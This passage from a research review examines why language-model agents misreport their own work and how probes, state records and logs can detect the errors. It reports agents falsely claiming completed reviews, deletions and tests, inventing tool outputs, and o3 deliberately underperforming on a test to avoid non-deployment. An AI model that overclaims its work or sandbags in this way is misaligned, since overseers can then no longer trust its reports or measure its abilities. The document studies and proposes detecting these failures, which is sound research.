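Misbinding can't explain the claim about the laptop, because no laptop had appeared in the conversation. Transluce suggested that a lost record could explain some of the other claims. OpenAI's software discarded the model's reasoning after each turn, so the model no longer had access to it when a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer. The later fault in Claude Code had a similar effect, because it deleted Claude's old reasoning.

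Some commentators favoured the explanation that o3 was making a plausible guess. They pointed out that it also invented details that brought it no advantage, such as having done a task over a weekend, as a model might when imitating a person. Others replied that o3 would behave the same way if it had learned in training that graders believed such claims.

OpenAI's explanation was closer to the second view. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Either the training did not carry over to long reviews, or rewarding apparent success was not the only cause.

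### When a correct answer does not guide an action

Asking an agent afterwards what it did isn't enough to show that its report was deceptive. Even if it correctly answers that it never tested loader, it may not have known this when it wrote the report. A study of a different kind of failure shows why.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, move through a grid drawn in text to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid, reasoned and chose a direction. The researchers also asked it separate questions about the same grid, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall.

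In three selected cases where the model had chosen to walk into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Three cases can't show how common this is, but a broader analysis of the model's preferred direction as it reasoned found something similar. The preference changed from a best move to a worse one in 161 cases. In 66 of them, the model answered all six questions about its surroundings correctly both before and after the change.

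Okcu and colleagues also measured how far the model's actions fell short of what its activations implied:

Belief-action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

Suppose a probe of the activations gives a 90 per cent chance that the key is above the agent and a 10 per cent chance that it is to the left. If reaching the key is worth 1, moving up is worth 0.9 and moving left 0.1, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.8 between the two. On average, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it. These averages are rough because the researchers had to infer how much the model valued each position, and the inferred values correctly predicted only 45.2 per cent of its moves after reasoning.

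This study is relevant to how researchers should interpret a later admission, but it is not evidence about overclaims, because the model was choosing moves, not describing past work. Okcu and colleagues warn that their questions may have drawn out information the model had not used when it chose its move. Similarly, a direct question about loader could make an agent look up a record it ignored when it wrote its summary. That agent would resemble the models in the earlier cases, which computed or stored a value but failed to report it.

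### Tests that would separate the explanations

A better test would have agents perform many similar actions, some successfully, and then report on each one. The table lists what each explanation predicts. None of the studies in this section has tested these predictions together.

| Explanation | More similar actions | Direction of the errors | A clear list of actions just before the report |
|---|---|---|---|
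| Misbinding | More errors | Both for and against the agent | Fewer errors |
| Lost record | More errors if the record gets too long to keep | Depends on how the model fills the gap | Fewer errors |
| Plausible guess | Little change | Towards whatever usually happens | Fewer errors if the model uses the list |
| Reward for apparent success | More errors if the work gets harder | For the agent | Little change |
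| Knowing deception | Little change | For the agent | Little change, unless the list makes the agent expect to be caught |

To measure direction, researchers would need to compare two rates:

False credit = untested files reported as tested ÷ all untested files

False blame = tested files reported as untested ÷ all tested files

Comparing error counts rather than error rates would be misleading. Suppose an agent tests 4 of 20 files, then misreports a random 25 per cent of the tested files and 25 per cent of the untested ones. It will wrongly call four untested files tested and one tested file untested. Most of these errors make its work look more complete, but only because it left more files untested than it tested.

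Agents usually test the files they edit, so a model that guesses and a model trained to favor reporting success would both tend to claim they had tested a file when they hadn't. Researchers could tell the two apart by using a project where agents normally leave the testing to someone else. There, a guessing model should tend to say that it did not test the files, while a model trained to favor reporting success should still say that it did.

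To test for knowing deception, researchers could change what the agent stands to gain, or how likely it is to be caught, while leaving the record the same. A dispute about o3 shows how hard the results can be to interpret. *Why did my model do that* examines an arithmetic test on which o3 sometimes did badly on purpose after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. The writers then made changes meant only to clarify what the user wanted, such as adding a note that models were not supposed to see the rule about high scores. The deliberate mistakes stopped, which suggested that o3 had thought the user wanted a low score.

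A co-author of an earlier study of this behaviour replied that o3 did not underperform when a high score had other bad consequences, even with several wordings of the prompt. If so, confusion would not fully explain the behaviour. The two sides still disagreed about what the changes had shown, but agreed that researchers should be very cautious about concluding that a model is either misaligned or merely confused.

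### What existing results suggest

Misbinding does not easily explain the clearest overclaims. When Claude Sonnet 5 said it had read 240 proofs after opening one, it had almost no acts of reading to attach to the wrong files. In Smyth and colleagues' study, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Confusion between read and unread files would not obviously produce this pattern.

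*AgentDecept* (2026) describes similar cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of queries while trying to clear out an email account, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX invented the tool outputs and reference numbers for a product return that had failed. Neither agent attributed one item's real success to another item.

However, Smyth and colleagues' method could only catch agents claiming work they had not done. If an agent touched every file, the researchers recorded the run as complete without judging its report, so they would have missed an agent that read everything but said it had skipped some files. Their results show that false claims of work are common, but not how often agents deny work they did.

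A lost record is also less likely in these reviews, but still possible. The files for the largest job filled 76 per cent of the smallest context window among the closed models. That figure excludes the agents' own reasoning and tool calls, which also take up space.

There is some direct evidence that models misreport their work by making plausible guesses. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In some reports, the model restated the step in its correct form, as though describing the proof it expected to see. In those reports it also claimed to have checked every line, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification.

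Explicit incentives in a prompt clearly affect false reports. In *DecepEval* (2026), deception was more common under pressure than in neutral conditions on all three kinds of task. In one coding task, the prompt urged the agent to report progress and warned that an honest report of unchanged code would bring an immediate penalty. But Smyth and colleagues' agents overclaimed without such pressure, so a habit from training would have to explain their reports.

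Training can also reverse the direction of errors. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports how a version of GPT-5 trained this way did on a test for hallucinations, meaning invented claims. The model hallucinated without confessing in 2.9 per cent of cases, and confessed to a hallucination that had not happened in 11 per cent. Put as error rates, it failed to confess in about 7 per cent of the cases where it hallucinated and falsely confessed in about 21 per cent of those where it did not. The confessions were about answers rather than work done with tools, but they show that false reports don't have to favour the model.

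Some evidence also points to knowing deception. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to carry out a long calculation exactly as written, and they report that its written reasoning on such requests often revealed an intention to deceive the user about work it had not done. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that when tools or files failed, agents often knew they lacked the information they needed but gave a confident answer anyway. One commentary on Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an omission that the model seemed to recognise as deceptive.

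Written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it may not reflect the process that produced the report, so researchers can also look for signs of concealment in the model's activations. Anthropic did this when Claude Opus 4.6 refused a safety research task and gave a reason that made little sense. It found no signs of a false excuse beyond those the request itself had triggered. Anthropic separately concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive. Neither analysis concerned overclaims, but the same method could test whether a model represents a file as unread while claiming to have read it.

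### More than one cause

A single false report can have several causes. Suppose an agent edits 40 files and tests 20 of them. When it writes its report, it fails to retrieve the right result for 30 per cent of the files. If it writes "tested" whenever retrieval fails, it will correctly report all 20 tested files but also report six untested files as tested.

These errors all favour the agent, as they would if it were deceiving the user. But if retrieval gets worse as the number of similar files grows, the errors will too, as misbinding predicts. Weak retrieval leaves the agent uncertain about what it did, and a habit of reporting success leads it to resolve that uncertainty in its own favour. Giving the agent a clear list of its test results would help separate the two causes. If it used the list, the six errors should disappear, and any that remained would be harder to blame on weak retrieval.

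## How can binding errors be detected and reduced?

To check a binding, a person or program has to compare the model's answer with something else, such as the model's activations, a record in the text the model reads, or a log from the software around an agent.

### Reading whole facts from the activations

A probe that chose from a list of complete facts would need a separate label for every combination of person and attribute. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, avoided this by reading the parts of a fact separately and then joining them. They used short texts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food, and a 13-billion-parameter model called Tulu-2-13b. Their *propositional probes* work in three steps:

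1. Four *domain probes*, for names, countries, jobs and foods, examine the activations at every token. Each has one direction for every value it knows, and reports the value that matches best, or nothing if no match is strong enough. At "Italy", the country probe should report Italy and the others nothing.
2. A similarity score measures the strength of the binding between two tokens.
3. For each country, job and food, the method chooses the name with the highest score. If "Italy" scores higher with "Carol" than with "Samuel", the result is LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

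The score uses a *binding subspace*, a small set of directions in which an entity's activations match those of its attribute. To find it, the researchers erased the bindings in a text by moving the two people's binding vectors to their midpoint and doing the same for the two attributes. The model then had to guess, so it gave the right answers an average probability of 50 per cent. Next, they worked out which small changes would restore the bindings. If F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answers after a change x at an entity and a change y at its attribute, the subspace comes from:

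H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y

H is large for directions that affect the answer in combination, as a matching pair of markers should. The 50 strongest directions in a 5,120-dimensional space were enough to swap the bindings of two people without changing anything else.

The table compares the facts the probes recovered with the model's answers to direct questions. The score is the number of facts that appear in both the true list and the recovered list, divided by the number that appear in either. For example, a recovered list with the two people's countries swapped and the other four facts right would score 4/8, or 50 per cent.

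| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 99% |
| Short stories | 98% | 90% |
| Spanish translations | 78% | 78% |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 49% | 99% |
| Short stories after "Always answer the opposite" | 48% | 90% |
| Spanish translations, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% | 68% |

The probes worked on new kinds of text even though they were trained only on template sentences. But they recovered all six facts for only 55 per cent of the stories, compared with 93 per cent for direct questions.

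In the last three rows, the probes recovered facts that the model had misreported. However, a model that gives the opposite answer may well have computed the right one first, so these tests show that the probes can detect a distorted report, but not that they can detect a model's own binding mistakes. If the activations link the wrong person to Italy, the probes will output the wrong person too. In a test of gender stereotypes, for example, the probes were less accurate when a text described a woman in a stereotypically male job or a man in a stereotypically female one, though they were less biased than the model's answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias partly affects the binding itself.

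The method also had trouble with more than two people. In a text about three, the score did not clearly separate the second from the third. Because the method infers the relation from the type of attribute, it can't distinguish the country where someone lives from the country where they were born. The grid of entities and relations that Dai and colleagues found might help it make that distinction. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) suggests that ordinary linear probes could also miss bindings that a model stores as tensor products, because reading them requires multiplying activations together, which these probes don't do.

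Binding errors are even harder to detect and reduce when states change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found no complete representation of the boxes' states that a probe could read, and cancelling the remove tag fixes only some omissions.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

Ravulapalli and colleagues used a simpler probe that reads one attribute at the end of a question, and they tested it on more models. They turned it into an error detector with this score:

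c = the probe's confidence if it agrees with the model's answer, or minus that confidence if it disagrees

If the probe is 80 per cent confident that Ben signed and the model answers "Ann", c is −0.8. C separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, by an average of 0.079 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it did not clearly beat measuring how widely the model spread its probability over the possible answers, which needs no probe.

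Inserting the probe's reading into the prompt just before the question raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 percentage points in six models, while inserting a wrong pairing in the same format lowered it by 9.6 points. The one model that was already right 94 per cent of the time fell to 89 per cent. A developer would therefore want to use such a repair only on models or questions with many errors.

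These lists paired words at random, so associations between words can't reveal the pairings. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) warns that probes can succeed by using such associations, and that fixed word vectors, which contain nothing about the particular text, pass several controls meant to rule this out.

A correct probe reading doesn't show where the model went wrong. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers. Suppose a model always gives "Ann" a score of 0, and gives "Ben" −2 when Ann is right and −1 when Ben is right. It answers "Ann" every time, but anyone who saw both scores could work out the right answer. A probe of earlier activations would be correct on all of the model's errors, even though the model's scores still contained the information needed to answer correctly.

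They then compared the two kinds of reading on 193 errors by a fully trained Pythia-1.4B. A classifier using the final activations recovered the right answer 14.0 per cent of the time, and one using the answer scores did so 18.1 per cent of the time, but the two did not differ reliably on the researchers' main measure. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* used activation patching in three model families and found that late attention layers tended to restore correct bindings, while late feed-forward layers tended to corrupt them.

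Agents can also have the right information and fail to act on it. In a collection of 11,583 attempts to repair software, 27 per cent of the failed attempts were ones in which the agent opened a file that needed a change but never edited it. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that nobody has shown a link between these omissions and binding errors. A probe could detect that such an agent had read the right file, but it would not make the agent edit it.

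### Keeping the current state in the text

Written reasoning, and listing the entities before reasoning, both put bindings into text that the model can look up. An explicit *state record* does this for a whole task and gives each kind of information a fixed place. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* tested one in an agent that writes novels. The record has three parts:

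| Part | What it contains | How the agent updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Character states | Each character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition | A new description replaces the old one |
| Past events | Completed events that may matter later and are not in the outline | The agent adds entries |
| Open requirements | Clues, unanswered questions and promises that the story still has to resolve | The agent adds entries, then removes them once the story resolves them |

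For each chapter, the agent receives the outline and the record but not the earlier chapters, which it can search or reread. After writing the chapter, it submits one update. Each description belongs to a named character, which helps prevent misbinding, and replacing a description removes stale values.

The researchers compared this agent with one that had the same outline but rewrote a free-text summary after every chapter. Another model counted contradictions towards the end of each story. The table shows the number per 10,000 words:

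| Length of story | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, state record | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, state record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

The state record reduced contradictions in the longest stories by 39 per cent for DeepSeek and 23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. One GPT story shows how repeatedly rewriting a summary can corrupt a binding. Dr Vale says she was born in 1961, a later summary gives "approximately 1963", and a still later chapter gives 6 February 1963. In the version with a state record, she gave her birth year as 1969 and later descriptions repeated it.

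Some of the gain came from rereading. In DeepSeek's 20,000-word stories, the rate of contradictions rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the record, and to 9.8 without the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters. The effect on names varied by model. At 100,000 words, confused names fell from 0.75 to 0.19 per 10,000 words for DeepSeek, but only from 0.77 to 0.76 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

These counts are approximate. When the researchers inserted pairs of consistent statements as a control, the judging model still reported, in a quarter of cases, a contradiction of the type they were testing for. It also tended to count one real contradiction several times.

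A 100,000-word story cost $1.32 with the record and $1.39 with the summary. The costs were close because the provider charges much less for text it has recently processed, and the record repeats a lot of text. At the full input price, the story would have cost $2.28 with the record and about $1.64 with the summary. One record had grown to 18,500 words by the end of a 110,700-word story because the agent never deletes past events.

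The record can also preserve a mistake. In one story, the agent named a character Bishop Armitage in the first chapter but called him Bishop Haldane four chapters later. The agent recorded the new name, and later chapters used it. The system does not compare new entries with the earlier text, and agents used the tool for correcting chapters only 0.1 to 2.3 times per story on average. Wei and colleagues saw a similar problem when records of promises left out a cancellation.

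### Logs and ledgers

A log can avoid this problem if the software writes each entry when the agent uses a tool, instead of relying on the agent to describe what it did. A useful entry records the actor, the action, the object, the time and the result. The action and result need precise wording. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) distinguishes planning an action from carrying it out, attempting it from succeeding, reading a file from changing it, and claiming to have run a check from running it. An entry containing only "parser: tests" could leave several of these distinctions unclear.

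*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a claim about an agent should name the records that would settle it and who writes them. If that evidence is missing, the claim is undecidable rather than false. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on the related result that a record written only by the audited party can't show that nothing is missing. Protecting a log against changes doesn't solve this. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that a cryptographic fingerprint can show that an approval record still matches the version stored earlier, but that version could have been incomplete or wrong from the start.

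A *claim-to-evidence ledger* links each statement in a report to the entries that support it. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) describes a ledger that records each claim with its evidence, labels the relation between them, and sends the claim to the author for review. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a version for agents. It copies the record of a session, groups related entries, and adds labelled links, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can follow these links from a claim back to the original tool output.

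The ledger was tried on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a network analysis library. Its final report mentioned one passing test run. The ledger showed that an early run had covered the main behaviour, and that the agent had later added a safeguard for missing data and tested it separately. In the other, an air quality analysis, the ledger linked the reported daily pattern to its tables and plot, and to a failed script the agent had repaired.

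These examples show that the links can help a reviewer, but Kim and colleagues did not measure how many false claims reviewers caught or how much time the links saved. Because a model creates the groups and links, it could introduce a new binding error by attaching a claim to the wrong evidence. The system therefore keeps the original entries available.

The underlying comparison of reports with tool records is better supported, because Smyth and colleagues used it to find hundreds of misleading reviews. However, its reliability depends on how detailed the records are. In 17.8 per cent of the runs in which agents had seen at least one line of every file, they had read less than half of the lines overall. If a log recorded only which files an agent opened, a false claim of a complete review would appear correct in these runs.

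### Checking a summary against a log

Suppose two agents work on a project and the software keeps this log:

| Entry | Time | Actor | Action | Object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Agent A | Ran tests | parser | 3 failed |
| 2 | 09:20 | Agent B | Edited | parser | Saved |
| 3 | 09:30 | Agent B | Ran tests | parser | All passed |
| 4 | 09:40 | Agent A | Edited | loader | Saved |

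A model then writes a summary and is supposed to cite an entry for every claim: "Agent A edited parser (entry 2). Three parser tests fail (entry 1). Agent A edited loader (entry 4). Agent B updated the user guide."

| Claim | Does it cite an entry? | Do the details match? | Is there a newer result? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A edited parser | Yes | No, agent B did | No | Misbinding |
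| Three parser tests fail | Yes | Yes | Yes, in entry 3 | Stale value |
| Agent A edited loader | Yes | Yes | No | Supported |
| Agent B updated the user guide | No | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare | Unsupported |

Requiring a citation catches only the claim about the user guide. Comparing the details with the cited entry catches the misbinding, but the stale claim passes because entry 1 does record three failures. Catching the stale claim requires searching for later entries about the same object. Finding omissions requires checking each log entry against the summary, which here would show that no claim mentions entry 3, the successful test.

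The search for newer results has to consider what each action affects. If agent B edited parser again at 09:50, the successful test at 09:30 would no longer cover the current version, even though no later test contradicts it. A program could apply such rules to claims with separate fields for actor, action and object. If the summary is ordinary prose, a model first has to extract those fields, and it could misbind them.

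None of these checks catches a wrong log entry. Suppose agent A started agent B as a helper, and the software recorded B's edit in entry 2 under A's name. The false claim would then match the log. A separate record that the agents can't write to, such as the history in a version-control system, might reveal the error if it identifies B correctly.

### A test for binding errors in agents

To measure how often agents make binding errors and under what conditions, an experimenter could have an agent run a tool on eight files that returns a different random code word for each. Separate software logs the results. The agent then has to report the latest code for four of the files in its own words, without access to the log. The codes are random so that the agent can't guess them from the file names, and unique so that a wrong code can be traced to the tool result it came from. Results such as "passed"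 and "failed" could not be traced this way, because many files would share them.

Researchers would change one factor at a time:

| Factor | Values to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entities | 4, 8, 16 or 32 files | Total length, using unrelated tool output as padding, and the number of files in the question |
| Similar names | "parser" and "export", or "report_v1" and "report_v2" | Number of tokens in each name |
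| Updates | 1, 2, 4 or 8 successive codes per file | Total length, replacing missing updates with unrelated lines |
| Distance | 1,000, 8,000 or 64,000 tokens between the last code and the question | Total length, by moving the same padding from before the codes to after them |

Suppose the tool first returned "amber" for parser and later "cobalt", and its latest code for export was "olive". The agent's answer for parser would receive one of these scores:

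| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "Cobalt" | Correct |
| "Olive" | Misbinding |
| "Amber" | Stale value |
| No code, or "I don't know" | Omission |
| A code that the tool never returned | Invention |

If the agent gave an old code from another file, the answer would count as both misbound and stale.

Even a high rate of misbinding could come from guessing. An agent that remembered the eight current codes, but not which file each belonged to, would guess right 12.5 per cent of the time and misbind the rest. There would be better evidence that the agent had confused particular files if the wrong codes came more often than chance predicts from files with names similar to the correct file's, or from files next to it in the log.

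About 430 independent answers per condition would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5 and 10 per cent. Researchers would need more than 430 because four answers from the same session are not fully independent. With an open model, they could also run a probe at the point where the agent gives each code. If the probe finds the right code when the agent gives a wrong one, that would suggest a problem in using the information. Other errors could come from any earlier stage or from a limitation of the probe.
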